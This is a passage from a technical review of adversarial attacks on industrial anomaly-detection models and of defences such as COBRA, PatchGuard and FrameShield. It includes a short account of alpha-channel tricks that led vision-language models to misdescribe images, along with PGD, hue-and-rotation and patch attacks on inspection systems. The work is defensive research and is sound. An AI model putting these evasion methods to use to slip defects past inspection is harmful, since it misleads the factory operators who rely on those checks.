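$$\mathrm{MD}_k(z)=(z-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k)$$

where μ_k is the average feature vector of class k and Σ describes how features vary within classes. The inverse of Σ magnifies directions in which familiar images hardly vary. If the standard deviation in one direction is 0.01, a distance of 0.05 from the average contributes 25 to the result. In a direction with a standard deviation of 1, the same distance contributes 0.0025. An attacker can therefore change the score greatly by moving the features very slightly in the right directions.

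The AUROC with this score fell from 97.98% to 41.33%. A relative version, which subtracts the distance to a single distribution fitted to all the familiar images, fell only from 97.11% to 71.84%. The subtraction may help because both distances magnify many of the same directions, so subtracting one from the other cancels part of the attacker's gain. Khan and Krawczyk found that AnomalyDINO also collapses without a defence, even though its cosine distance does not rescale directions in this way.

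Later work has not overturned Fort's result for CLIP. *ATAC* (2025), which proposes a way to correct attacked images, still describes CLIP as highly vulnerable in ordinary classification. In *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated images that place a small classifier on a fixed, publicly available transformer. At 8/255, white-box PGD reduced the AUROC of the CLIP version from 88% to 0% and that of the DINOv2 version from 83% to 32%. Musso and colleagues suggest that DINOv2's training gives it a more stable feature space. The attack had only 14 steps, though, and a longer one might lower DINOv2's AUROC further.

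Musso and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows which transformer the detector uses but nothing about the classifier on top. The attacker trains a substitute classifier and runs PGD against it. The CLIP version still fell to 0%, and the DINOv2 version to 49%. Many anomaly detectors use the same public transformers, so keeping the rest of the detector secret may protect them less than it seems. But training the substitute required 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images, and someone attacking a factory would have to find or make an equivalent set of normal and defective parts.

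### Why anomaly scores are so exposed

A defective image x stays above the threshold τ under attack only if its margin is larger than the greatest drop in score that the attacker can cause:

$$S(x)-\tau>\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big(S(x)-S(x+\delta)\big)$$

Training on normal images alone controls neither side of this inequality. The loss is never computed on defects, so it does not reward a large margin around them or limit how steeply the score can fall near them. Nafez and colleagues describe this as the main weakness of detectors such as PatchCore and ReContrast. Even if the designer adds attacked images to the training set, those images will still show only normal products.

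A high clean AUROC does not imply a large margin either, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose every normal image scores 0.10 and every defective one 0.12, which gives an AUROC of 100%. An attack that shifts each score by 0.011 can raise the normal images to 0.111 and lower the defective ones to 0.109, and the AUROC drops to 0%. CFA's complete reversal on toothbrushes could have come from a gap this narrow.

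Frozen features are another weak point. GeneralAD and SimpleNet take features from a pre-trained network, distort some of them to imitate anomalies, and train a small network to tell the distorted features from the originals. This does not make the features more stable when the pixels change, because the pre-trained network stays frozen. Its original training used ordinary images and did not teach it to give nearly the same features for an image and its attacked copy. Some sensitivity is also useful, because the features have to register a hairline scratch that changes few pixels.

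The lack of real defects in training and the reliance on frozen features are reasonable explanations, but they cannot be complete. Nafez and colleagues trained a version of PatchGuard on pseudo-anomalies with known locations, without attacking any of the images. Its transformer started from random weights, so it had no frozen features. On MVTec AD it scored 94.7% for detection and 97.4% for localisation, but under attack it fell to 12.9% and 12.5%. DRAEM, which also trains on pseudo-anomalies, collapses too. So do ordinary image classifiers, although they have real examples of every class. None of these models was trained to keep its output stable under the worst small change to an image. The lack of real defects and the reliance on frozen features mainly make that training harder to add.

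### Rotations and changes of colour

An attacker does not need to control every pixel. In *Investigating the Semantic Robustness of CLIP-based Zero-Shot Anomaly Segmentation*, Stangl, Arvinte and colleagues (2024) changed only three numbers per image: the rotation angle (by up to 90° either way), the hue and the saturation. They attacked WinCLIP, which needs no training images of the product. It compares parts of the image at several scales with text descriptions of normal and damaged objects, and builds an anomaly map from the similarities.

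For each image, an optimiser took up to 200 steps to find the three values that most damaged the map. Its objective had the same form as Khan and Krawczyk's, with separate averages for normal and defective pixels. Stangl and colleagues then rotated the map back to align it with the annotated defect. They used only objects whose orientation does not matter, and they limited the changes so that a person could still see the defect clearly.

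On MVTec AD, WinCLIP's pixel AUROC fell from 80.1% to 59.8% and its PRO from 64.2% to 23.6%. On VisA, its pixel AUROC fell from 76.4% to 40.3% and its PRO from 55.4% to 16.0%. These drops are smaller than those PGD causes in other detectors, but the attacker here controls only three numbers, whereas PGD can change 150,528 colour values. The damage again looks milder in pixel AUROC, which fell by a quarter on MVTec AD, than in PRO, which fell by nearly two thirds.

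Even when every image received the same hue shift, the pixel AUROC changed by up to 15 percentage points for objects such as pills and metal nuts. Rotating every image by the same angle changed it by up to 10 points for capsules. Hue shifts had no effect on the screw images, which are greyscale. Because these changes don't have to be chosen for each image, a differently mounted camera or a badly set white balance might cause similar errors without an attacker.

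Stangl and colleagues also tested a version of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned to resist small adversarial changes. Its pixel AUROC on MVTec AD fell by only 13.5 points, compared with 32.7 for the same model without the fine-tuning. But its AUROC before the attack was 37.7%, worse than guessing, so it had less room to fall. This suggests that simply swapping a robust CLIP into WinCLIP may not work well.

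Results like these do not carry over directly to detectors that learn from normal images. Such a detector learns what colour the product should be, and a pill of the wrong colour may really be defective. If the detector gives a normal pill a higher score after a large change of hue, that score may be correct. An attack that changes hue is a fair test only if the change stays within what the factory would accept.

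### Hiding a picture in the transparency channel

Some image files store a fourth number for each pixel, in addition to its red, green and blue values. This alpha value gives the pixel's opacity, from 0 for fully transparent to 1 for fully opaque. An image viewer uses it to blend the pixel with the background, but many computer vision programs discard it. The picture a person sees can therefore differ from the one a model processes, even though both come from the same file.

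Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Visual security defense for industrial inspection based on computer vision*, exploited this gap. On a white background, which has brightness 1, a pixel of stored brightness C and opacity α appears to a person with brightness

$$E=\alpha C+(1-\alpha)$$

To make the person see E while the model receives C, the attacker solves for the opacity:

$$\alpha=\frac{1-E}{1-C}$$

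If the visible pixel should have brightness 0.8 and the hidden one 0.2, the opacity α must be 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Since α cannot exceed 1, the hidden picture must be at least as dark as the visible one at every pixel. Jiang and colleagues hid a cat behind a picture of a metal screw thread. Other hidden pictures led ChatGPT-4o, Kimi and DeepSeek-VL2 to describe the screw thread as a dog or a forest.

Their test on defect inspection used YOLO, an object detector that learns from labelled defects and draws boxes around them. They put disguised images into its training set, and its mean average precision, a standard measure for object detectors, fell by 14.6%. In an earlier paper from the same group, *An Integrated and Robust Vision System*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) instead gave disguised images to an already trained YOLO model for finding defects in screw threads. Its precision, the share of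 its reported defects that were real, fell from 88.1% to 1.7%, and its recall, the share of real defects it found, fell from 79.4% to 12.8%.

The change is imperceptible, as both papers say, to a person looking at the blended image, but the model receives a different picture altogether. The attack therefore reveals a fault in how the software handles files and provides little evidence about the model's stability. Blending the image with its background before analysis, or refusing files with a transparency channel, would prevent the attack. Jiang and colleagues instead compare the two versions of each image and flag the image if they differ too much. On 1,000 clean and 1,000 disguised images, this missed 4.6% of the disguised ones and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the clean ones.

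Neither paper tests an anomaly detector or an anomaly map. A detector that discards the alpha channel would presumably receive the hidden picture too. To get a faulty part through, the attacker could hide a picture of a good part, provided the picture was dark enough at every pixel. The detector would be more likely to flag a picture of something unrelated, such as a cat.

### Getting at the camera or the product

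*Towards Robustifying Image Classifiers against the Perils of Adversarial Attacks* (2022) considers how an attacker might reach the digital images at a Philips factory in Drachten, the Netherlands, where a camera checks the logos printed on products. The attacker could break into the camera, the server that runs the model, or the separate server where staff train the model before copying it to the production line by hand. In the experiments, gradient-based attacks greatly reduced a convolutional classifier's accuracy on one of two datasets but had only a slight effect on the other. *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (2023) describes another test of classifiers for visual inspection, in which every defence failed against PGD. Neither study involved localisation.

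An attacker who can alter only the physical product has fewer options. According to *Adversarial Patch and Camouflage Attacks on Aerial Object Detection*, a 2026 review, printing and rephotographing a small perturbation largely destroys it. An adversarial patch survives better because its colours can differ strongly from their surroundings. The review covers aircraft and drone images, but changing light and limited print quality also affect attacks on inspection cameras.

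Fu and colleagues also tested high-contrast patches on their thread inspector, adding them to the image files rather than printing them. The model reported more false defects (precision fell from 88.1% to 75.4%) but missed fewer real ones (recall rose from 79.4% to 84.0%). Changing the balance between the colour channels hid more defects, reducing recall to 37.3%.

Patches pose a different problem for an anomaly detector than for an object detector. Causing a false alarm is easy, since any unexpected sticker on a product is an anomaly that the detector should flag. Hiding a defect is much harder, because the sticker must avoid a high anomaly score itself while lowering the scores of a defect elsewhere in the image. A sticker placed over the defect would hide it from a human inspector as well. A transformer's attention might make it possible to hide a defect from a distance, but there appears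 to be no published test of whether a printed patch can do this, or of how any physical attack affects an anomaly map.

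## Training on attacked artificial defects

Adversarial training is the standard way to keep a model's output stable under small changes. At every step it attacks the current batch of training images and then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the damage. For weights θ, images x with correct answers y, and a loss L, the aim is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big]$$

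In adversarial training, the inner maximisation is the attack, usually ten steps of PGD, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. Image classifiers can use this method directly because they are trained on examples of every class. A one-class anomaly detector is trained only on normal images, so the anomalous examples must come from another source.

### Why normal images are not enough

When every training image is normal, the attack can only raise scores, so the model learns to keep scores low but not to keep the score of an attacked defect high. A detector that gave every image a score of zero would do perfectly in this training, because no attack could change its output, but it would never detect a defect.

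Nafez and colleagues tried to make two detectors trained without defects more robust. They gave PatchCore an adversarially trained feature extractor and retrained ReContrast on attacked images. On MVTec AD at 8/255, detection AUROC under attack was 14.3% for PatchCore and 5.1% for ReContrast. Localisation was no better than 17.2% for either. Adding attacked normal images to PatchCore's memory bank did not help. This is unsurprising, because a fuller bank also gives attacked defects more stored features to resemble.

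### Outliers from other datasets

Outlier exposure, a technique from 2018, adds images from an unrelated dataset to the training set and labels them as anomalies. Three later methods, ALOE, ATOM and ATD, combine it with adversarial training. Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025) showed in *RODEO* that the choice of outliers strongly affects performance. ALOE and ATD normally use Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. When the team replaced it with house numbers, handwritten digits or random noise, both methods became much worse at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, especially under attack.

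The paper explains this with a simple model. Normal images are points scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 1, real anomalies scatter around a point a, and the training outliers around a point a′. The best classifier puts its boundary halfway between zero and a′. If an attacker can move every point by a distance ε, the two error rates add up to

$$\Big[1-\Phi\Big(\frac{\lVert a'\rVert}{2}-\varepsilon\Big)\Big]+\Big[1-\Phi\Big(\frac{a^{\top}a'}{\lVert a'\rVert}-\frac{\lVert a'\rVert}{2}-\varepsilon\Big)\Big]$$

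where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The first bracket is the rate of false alarms and the second the rate of missed anomalies. Suppose the real anomalies lie at a distance of 4, the outliers lie in the same direction, and ε is 0.5. With outliers at a distance of 4, the boundary is at 2 and the attacker gets 6.7% of the anomalies past it. With outliers at 8, the boundary is at 4 and the attacker gets 69% past.

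This argument concerns a fixed boundary, but the experiments measure AUROC, which does not depend on the boundary. In the model, moving the outliers further out in the same direction leaves the ranking of the points unchanged, so the theorem cannot by itself explain the drop. A companion result about direction is more relevant. It shows that the classifier misses every real anomaly if all the outliers lie on one side of the normal data and the anomalies lie on the other. Outliers spread in all directions produce a boundary that encloses the normal data, so the variety of the outliers should matter at least as much as their nearness to the normal data.

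RODEO generates outliers that are meant to be both varied and close to the normal images. It needs a word for the normal object, such as "screw", which it uses to find related words, such as "nail", and to create descriptions of damage, such as "broken screw". It then adds a random amount of noise to a normal image, and a diffusion model removes the noise step by step while CLIP steers the result towards one of the new words or descriptions. Because the amount of noise varies, some outliers stay closer to the original image than others. A filter removes outliers that still match the original word too well, and a classifier then trains on attacked versions of the normal images and the remaining outliers.

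Over eleven datasets, RODEO averages 83.7% on clean images and 63.5% under attack, with an attack budget of 8/255 for small images and 2/255 for larger ones. On MVTec AD, it scores only 61.5% on clean images and 14.9% under attack. Using plain ImageNet photographs as outliers gives 69.3% under attack on CIFAR-10 but 0.0% on MVTec AD. A likely reason is that a scratched screw is still a screw, so a network trained to tell screws from other objects, such as nails, learns little about scratches. The description "broken screw" may not be specific enough to make up for this.

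### COBRA and its opposite pairs

COBRA, the method from *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez et al., 2025), makes anomalies by distorting normal images. It applies at least two distortions in random order. The options include shuffling the quarters of the image, rotating it, blurring it heavily, and copying a square to another place.

Some distorted images still look normal, such as a rotated round washer, so COBRA checks each one. It trains a small network to recognise which distortion was applied to an image and fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to that network's features of normal images. A distorted image passes only if it is as improbable under this mixture as the least probable 5% of normal training images; otherwise, COBRA distorts it again.

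The training is contrastive. Ordinary contrastive learning makes two lightly altered views of each image, pulls their feature vectors together, and pushes away the vectors of all other images in the batch. For anomaly detection this has an unwanted side effect. Two good screws are different images, so training pushes them apart as well, and an attack computed from this loss wastes part of its effort on making one good screw resemble another. COBRA gives extra weight to one pair that certainly belongs apart, an image and its own distorted copy, which the paper calls an opposite pair. The loss for an image x is

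$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{x_j\in P(x_i)}\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(x_i,x_j)/t}-e^{\mathrm{sim}(x_i,\Upsilon(x))/t}}{\sum_{x_k\in P(x_i)\cup N(x)}e^{\mathrm{sim}(x_i,x_k)/t}}$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity of two images' feature vectors, and t is a constant that sets how sensitive the loss is to it. P(x_i) holds the other views of the same image, including its attacked version, N(x) holds the other images in the batch, and Υ(x) is the distorted copy. If t = 0.5, two views have a similarity of 0.9, and the similarity to the distorted copy is 0.2, the numerator is 6.05 − 1.49 = 4.56. An attack that raises the distorted copy's similarity to 0.8 cuts the numerator to 1.10, so the loss rises steeply and training has to counteract that change.

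Other normal images remain in the denominator, so COBRA weakens the unwanted push between normal images but does not remove it. The logarithm is also undefined if the distorted copy is more similar than the other view, so an implementation has to guard against that case. A second loss trains a classifier to separate normal from distorted images. At test time, the anomaly score is the negative of the highest similarity between the test image and any normal training image.

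COBRA uses ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, and produces no anomaly map. On MVTec AD, it reaches 89.1% on clean images and 75.1% under attack at 2/255, compared with 30.1% under attack for the best earlier defended detector in the comparison. Across ten other datasets, it averages 84.1% on clean images and 65.8% under attack. The protection does not extend far beyond the perturbation budget used in training, which the paper gives as 4/255 in one place and 2/255 in another. At 8/255, the result on MVTec AD drops to 34.2%. Training on MVTec AD takes 95 hours, compared with 9 hours without attacks.

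In the ablations, ordinary contrastive loss with the same distorted images gives 58.7% under attack on MVTec AD. Adding the opposite pairs raises this to 68.2%, and adding the classifier raises it to 75.1%. The choice of artificial anomalies makes a much larger difference. The next table gives AUROC in per cent at 2/255 for COBRA with different training anomalies. In the ImageNet task, one kind of object is normal and all the others are anomalies.

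| Training anomalies | MVTec AD, clean | MVTec AD, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 10.8 | 72.8 | 32.5 |
| Rotated images | 61.4 | 12.9 | 82.7 | 58.2 |
| CutPaste (a piece of the image pasted elsewhere) | 86.2 | 70.8 | 67.5 | 43.4 |
| Dream-OOD (pictures from a large image generator) | 68.6 | 36.4 | 87.3 | 64.1 |
| COBRA's own distortions | 89.1 | 75.1 | 85.2 | 57.0 |

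On industrial images, training with rotated images as artificial anomalies is hardly better than training with none, while CutPaste alone achieves most of what COBRA's full set of distortions does. On ImageNet, rotation works better than CutPaste. Artificial anomalies apparently have to differ from normal images in the same way real ones do, locally for a scratch and as a whole for a different object.

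### What an artificial defect needs

PatchGuard applies the same idea to localisation. Nafez and colleagues require its pseudo-anomalies to have a known location and to be close to the normal data in content and style. (An unrelated 2021 defence against adversarial patches in image classification is also called PatchGuard.)

Training every patch score under attack requires a known defect location, because the loss needs a correct answer for every patch and an image-level label does not provide one. COBRA's rotations and heavy blurs change the entire image, so there is no defective region to mark. A memory bank could in principle produce a map from robust features without marked defects, but PatchCore reached only 10.3% after the change of feature extractor, which is not encouraging.

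Artificial defects should closely resemble normal images because a network can learn to recognise an easy defect by a crude feature. If every artificial defect is a brightly coloured square, the network may learn to find bright squares under any attack but still miss a hairline scratch under attack. The COBRA paper offers some indirect evidence that closeness matters. It compares artificial images with normal ones using the Fréchet inception distance, which is calculated from the features of two sets of images and is lower for more similar sets. On MVTec AD, COBRA's distortions score 129, and three image generators score 163, 227 and 245. The corresponding AUROCs under attack fall from 75.1% to 38.7%, 36.4% and 25.3%. The four methods also differ in other ways, so closeness may not be the only cause.

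Artificial defects can also be too similar to normal images, so COBRA filters out those that still look normal. When Mirzaei and colleagues removed this filter, COBRA's results on MVTec AD fell from 89.1% to 76.0% on clean images and from 75.1% to 68.2% under attack.

Adversarial training places a stricter limit on artificial defects. Suppose an artificial stain differs from the clean surface by at most 16 steps out of 255 in every colour value. With a budget of 8 steps, an attacker can move both the clean and stained images to the midpoint between them. The attacked images are then identical, so no model can label both correctly, and training on them can only make the model's decisions less clear. Useful defects must therefore be local and match the product's style, but differ from the clean surface by more than twice the budget in at least some colour values.

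### How PatchGuard makes a defect and trains on it

PatchGuard first estimates where the object is, because a distortion in an empty background would poorly imitate a defective product. It applies Grad-CAM to a standard ResNet18 trained to classify photographs. Grad-CAM uses the classifier's gradients to produce a saliency map, a grid of values that are high in the parts of the image that most influenced the classification.

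A single saliency map can depend on incidental colour or lighting. PatchGuard therefore makes three mild variants of the image, for instance with shifted colours, in greyscale or with slight noise, and multiplies the saliency maps of all four images point by point. The maps line up because these changes don't move anything in the image. A point with a saliency of 0.8 in all four maps has a product of 0.41, while a point with 0.8 in one map and 0.2 in the others has a product of only 0.006. The product thus preserves the region that the classifier relies on regardless of colour, which is usually the object.

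PatchGuard picks a random anchor point in this region and centres a rectangle on it. The width and height are each between 5% and 30% of the image's, or about 11 to 67 pixels at 224 × 224, and the rectangle is rotated by up to 45° in either direction. On average it covers about 3% of the image. Several severe distortions, such as strong noise, large rotations or elastic warping, then change the pixels inside the rectangle and leave the rest alone:

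$$x'=t_1\big(\dots t_k(x_{\mathrm{masked}})\dots\big)+(x-x_{\mathrm{masked}})$$

The rectangle serves as the defect mask. The model scores image patches, not pixels, so each patch is labelled anomalous if more than 5% of its pixels (at least ten of 196) lie inside the rectangle. This low threshold keeps small defects that straddle several patches from disappearing, but it also trains the model to mark defects as slightly too large.

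The transformer and its head then predict the probability that each of the 256 patches is anomalous. The training loss is the sum of the patches' cross-entropies plus a term that spreads out the attention of the last layer. Each batch contains normal images, their artificially damaged copies, and attacked versions of both. PGD-10 computes the attacks at 8/255 by increasing this loss, which pushes the predicted probability up for normal patches and down for artificially defective ones. Training runs for up to 300 passes through the data.

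The training loss does not include the image score, which is the average of the five highest patch scores. This could be a weakness, because five wrong patches out of 256 add little to a loss summed over all patches but can determine the image score.

### Results and what they cost

The table gives PatchGuard's AUROC in per cent on clean images and under PGD-1000 at 8/255.

| Dataset | Detection, clean | Detection, attacked | Localisation, clean | Localisation, attacked |
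|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 88.1 | 71.1 | 92.7 | 73.8 |
| VisA | 88.5 | 74.3 | 96.9 | 85.2 |
| BTAD | 85.3 | 82.1 | 93.2 | 73.0 |
| MPDD | 85.4 | 68.6 | 93.8 | 86.6 |
| WFDD | 84.2 | 65.0 | 94.6 | 71.6 |
| DTD-Synthetic | 91.5 | 60.5 | 95.9 | 74.8 |
| Head-CT | 97.3 | 90.4 | 93.6 | 89.3 |
| BraTS2021 | 94.3 | 81.0 | 97.7 | 94.5 |
| Average | 89.3 | 74.1 | 94.8 | 81.1 |

Among competing methods, RODEO has the best average detection score under attack, at 20.9%, and the undefended GLAD has the best average localisation score, at 13.6%. PatchGuard's lead is so large that moderate flaws in the tests would not erase it.

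The comparison leaves out COBRA, the most relevant competitor for detection. A rough comparison is possible at an attack budget of 2/255, which Nafez and colleagues also used to train and test PatchGuard. On MVTec AD, PatchGuard reaches 90.1% on clean images and 80.3% under attack, against COBRA's 89.1% and 75.1%. On VisA, the gap under attack is four points, although PatchGuard is far better on clean images (89.6% against 75.2%). COBRA, a small convolutional network that uses no defect masks, thus comes within about five points of PatchGuard's robust detection. This suggests that training on attacked artificial defects matters more for detection than using a transformer does. PatchGuard's contribution to pixel-level localisation is clearer than its contribution to detection.

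Localisation under attack averages 80.9% over the ten object categories of MVTec AD, but only 59.6% over the five textures. Part of the difference may come from the plain backgrounds of many object images, whose pixels are easy to rank below a defect. Searching for a foreground also helps little on carpet or wood, where the product fills the whole image. Nafez and colleagues acknowledge that their saliency maps inherit any biases of the pre-trained ResNet18 and are not guaranteed to find the right region.

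On screws, PatchGuard's detection AUROC is only 55.4% even without an attack, barely above chance, though its pixel AUROC is 93.8%. Either a few high scores on normal patches or real thread defects that look unlike distorted rectangles would be enough to cause this. Capsules score higher under attack (79.6%) than without it (71.8%), as do carpets in COBRA's results (84.9% against 60.7%). This suggests that the attack did not find the most damaging change.

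Nafez and colleagues are generous in calling PatchGuard's loss of performance on clean images slight and acceptable in exchange for robustness. PatchCore's 99.1% on MVTec AD means it ranks about one pair of normal and defective images in 110 the wrong way round. At 88.1%, PatchGuard gets one pair in eight wrong. This loss would affect a factory every day, whether or not anybody ever attacked its system.

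Adversarial training accounts for only part of the loss. Without it, the same pipeline reaches 94.7% on clean detection, about four points below PatchCore, perhaps because its transformer starts from random weights instead of pre-trained features. Training against attacks at 8/255 lowers clean detection by another 6.6 points. Reducing the training budget to 2/255 recovers only two of those points, giving 90.1%.

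### Which parts of the recipe matter

Several variants of PatchGuard help separate the effect of the artificial defects from the effect of attacking them. Nafez and colleagues also retrained six earlier detectors with adversarial methods adapted to each. All results below are AUROC in per cent on MVTec AD at 8/255.

| Detector | Detection, clean | Detection, attacked | Localisation, clean | Localisation, attacked |
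|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard | 88.1 | 71.1 | 92.7 | 73.8 |
| PatchGuard without adversarial training | 94.7 | 12.9 | 97.4 | 12.5 |
| PatchGuard with CutPaste defects | 79.1 | 60.3 | 83.9 | 60.8 |
| PatchGuard with FPI defects | 78.9 | 62.1 | 84.3 | 63.8 |
| PatchGuard with NSA defects | 81.7 | 66.5 | 85.1 | 65.0 |
| PatchGuard with GLASS defects | 83.2 | 62.0 | 86.7 | 67.0 |
| GLASS, retrained | 84.2 | 26.7 | 85.9 | 21.2 |
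| GeneralAD, retrained | 84.6 | 24.7 | 83.7 | 21.8 |
| DRAEM, retrained | 83.0 | 19.2 | 86.1 | 17.5 |
| SimpleNet, retrained | 91.1 | 18.1 | 94.1 | 19.5 |
| PatchCore, retrained | 92.3 | 14.3 | 89.1 | 10.3 |
| ReContrast, retrained | 93.8 | 5.1 | 94.5 | 17.2 |

Artificial defects give almost no protection unless the model is also trained on attacked versions of them. With that training, even the crudest generator, CutPaste, raises detection under attack from 12.9% to 60.3%. PatchGuard's own generator adds another 11 points. FPI and NSA insert pieces of other images, and NSA blends them in more smoothly. NSA does better than CutPaste on all four measures. This fits the idea that artificial defects should be close to normal data, but the effect is modest.

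The results for the retrained detectors are harder to explain. SimpleNet and GeneralAD distort features instead of images, so their feature extractors never learn from an attacked defect. But DRAEM and GLASS create defects in the images, record their locations, and in this experiment trained on attacked versions of them, so their results need another explanation. Nafez and colleagues suggest that such generators fall short because some provide no masks or do not take the foreground into account. However, PatchGuard scores 62.0% with GLASS's defects, while GLASS itself scores only 26.7%, so the defects cannot be the main problem.

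The difference must lie in the rest of the system or in how well each adaptation worked. PatchGuard's attention term explains only some of it, since detection under attack on MVTec AD is still 60.7% without that term, far above GLASS. Another possible cause is that PatchGuard has a single path from pixels to patch scores and trains all of it against the attack it will face. DRAEM reconstructs the image with one network and compares the result with the original in another, which may be harder to train against attacks. The PatchGuard team also did the retraining and knew its own method best, so the developers of GLASS or DRAEM might have hardened theirs better.

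### From images to video

*FrameShield* (Nafez, Vasei and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to surveillance video, where the task is to find when an anomaly such as a fight or road accident happens, rather than where it appears in the image. The training labels record only whether a video contains an anomaly, but the detector has to score every 16-frame chunk.

The usual training method takes the highest chunk score as the score of the whole video. Attacking this score in training is weak because the gradient of a maximum flows only through the highest-scoring chunk, so the attack leaves the other chunks unchanged. A real attacker can change every frame. On the ShanghaiTech dataset, a model trained against attacks on the video's maximum score has an AUROC of 37.1% under a full attack, while FrameShield, which trains against attacks on every chunk, reaches 87.1%. This is good evidence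 for PatchGuard's requirement of a known location, because the training attack has to reach every output that an attacker can reach, and that requires a label for each one.

To get these labels, FrameShield first trains a model without attacks and uses its predictions to label the chunks of the anomalous videos. Because the predictions contain errors, it also makes artificial anomalies with exact labels. As in PatchGuard, it uses Grad-CAM on a ResNet18 to find a foreground region in a normal frame and severely distorts a rectangle around it. The rectangle then moves along a random curved path through the following frames, with new distortions in each.

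Distorting the foreground and moving the distorted rectangle both help. On ShanghaiTech, the AUROC under attack falls from 87.1% to 78.3% when FrameShield distorts a random region instead of the foreground, and to 72.4% when the rectangle stays still. The artificial anomalies also compensate for errors in the guessed labels. On the anomalous videos of MSAD, another surveillance dataset, training with guessed labels alone gives 21.7% under attack, artificial anomalies alone give 49.7%, and the two together give 60.2%.

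Over all test videos, FrameShield scores between 76.2% and 87.1% under attack on five datasets, while the seven undefended detectors in the main comparison score 12.1% or less. Two other undefended detectors, which use a language model to describe the video, score between 14.2% and 21.4% on the two datasets where Nafez and colleagues attacked them. These figures overstate how well FrameShield finds when an anomaly happened, because they include many entirely normal videos, which are easier to score. Within the anomalous videos of ShanghaiTech, its AUROC is 61.9% under attack and only 62.3% without one. On TAD, a set of traffic videos, it is no better than guessing without an attack (50.9%) and falls to 30.0% under one. Undefended detectors are not much better at this on clean video, so part of the weakness comes from the task and its sparse labels.

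The attack budget is 0.5/255, a sixteenth of PatchGuard's. Training failed at larger budgets. On ShanghaiTech, with correct labels for every frame, training at 0.5/255 gave 95.4% on clean videos and 90.1% under attack. Training at 1/255 gave 68.1% and 26.1%, even though the test attack stayed at 0.5/255. Nafez and colleagues attribute this to the size of the input, since a video gives the attacker far more values to change. A chunk of 16 frames has 16 times as many colour values as one image of the same size, but the budget per value is so small that the largest possible change to a chunk has only a quarter of the Euclidean length of the largest change allowed against PatchGuard.

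Ordinary video also can't store a change as small as half a step, so saving the attacked frames would round most of the change away. To use this attack as tested, someone would have to alter the decoded pixel values before the model receives them.

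## Whether wider attention makes a transformer harder to attack

PatchGuard combines artificial defects and adversarial training with a loss term that spreads out attention. Nafez and colleagues include this term because they expect a transformer to be harder to attack when each token draws on many others. Research on adversarial patches suggests nearly the opposite, because a token that draws on the whole image also draws on whatever an attacker has placed there. Each view has experimental support, but the experiments use different attacks.

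### Attention degree and the penalty

The attention degree of a layer, for a given image, is the average number of input tokens to which each output token gives substantial weight. With 256 tokens, "substantial" means more than 1/256, the weight each would get from an even spread. A token that puts 90% of its weight on itself and shares the rest evenly has a degree of 1, while one that spreads its weight evenly over 64 tokens has a degree of 64.

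PatchGuard's training adds a penalty to the loss:

$$R(x)=\frac{1}{\sum_i\sum_j\sum_k A_{ijk}\,\mathbb{1}(A_{ijk}\le\delta)},\qquad \delta=\frac{1}{256}$$

A_ijk is the weight that output token j gives to input token k in head i. The indicator 𝟙 is 1 for weights at or below the threshold δ and 0 otherwise, so the sum includes only the small weights. Training lowers R(x) by raising these small weights, and because each token's weights add up to one, the large weights have to fall.

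The threshold of one over the number of tokens works reasonably well. On MVTec AD, Nafez and colleagues found that doubling it raises scores under attack by less than a point but lowers clean detection by three points and clean localisation by four. The penalty acts on the attention layer in PatchGuard's head. Moving it one layer earlier lowers detection under attack from 71.1% to 69.4%, and moving it two layers earlier lowers it to 68.2%.

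The penalty seems too small to explain its effect. If every token in a single head puts 90% of its weight on itself, the small weights add up to 25.6 and R(x) is 0.039. Perfectly even attention would reduce R(x) to 0.004. The cross-entropy summed over 256 patches is about 27 when the model gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, so this reduction would lower the loss by only about a thousandth. Yet the penalty changes the results by around ten points. Either attention without the penalty is far more concentrated than in this example, or the published formula leaves out a scaling factor.

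### The argument for spreading attention

The theoretical case starts from an attacker who wants to change a layer's output by a chosen amount D. Let the columns of X be the tokens that enter the layer, W_v the matrix that turns tokens into values, and S the attention weights, with one column per output token. The output is W_v X S. With hats marking the attacked versions, the attacker needs

$$W_vXS-W_v\hat X\hat S=D$$

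The attack changes both the tokens and the attention weights. Writing ΔS for the change in the weights and moving it to the other side gives

$$W_v(X-\hat X)S=D+W_v\hat X\,\Delta S$$

To find the change in the tokens, δ = X − X̂, Nafez and colleagues undo the two multiplications with pseudo-inverses, marked by a plus sign. A pseudo-inverse equals the ordinary inverse if there is one and otherwise inverts as much of the matrix as possible. The result is

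$$\delta=U S^{+},\quad U=W_v^{+}(D+W_v\hat X\,\Delta S),\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert\le\lambda_{\max}\lVert U\rVert$$

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of S⁺. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a particular direction. The weights in each column of S add up to one, so the largest eigenvalue of S is 1, and that of its inverse is at least 1. It is exactly 1 if every token attends only to itself. Nafez and colleagues conclude that the attacker needs a larger δ when attention is spread out, and that narrow attention makes the network easier to attack.

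### Checking the argument on two tokens

Two tokens are enough to check this reasoning. Nafez and colleagues do not work through such a case, so what follows is a criticism of their published derivation and not one of their results. Suppose each token gives a share a of its weight to the other:

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}1-a&a\\a&1-a\end{pmatrix}$$

At a = 0 each token attends only to itself, and at a = 0.5 it attends equally to both tokens. S has eigenvalue 1 for changes that move both tokens in the same direction and 1 − 2a for changes that move them in opposite directions. The next table assumes that the attention weights stay fixed and that W_v leaves the tokens unchanged. Its last two columns give the change the attacker must make to each token to shift each output by 0.1.

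| a | Largest eigenvalue of S⁺ | Change needed, both outputs the same way | Change needed, outputs in opposite ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
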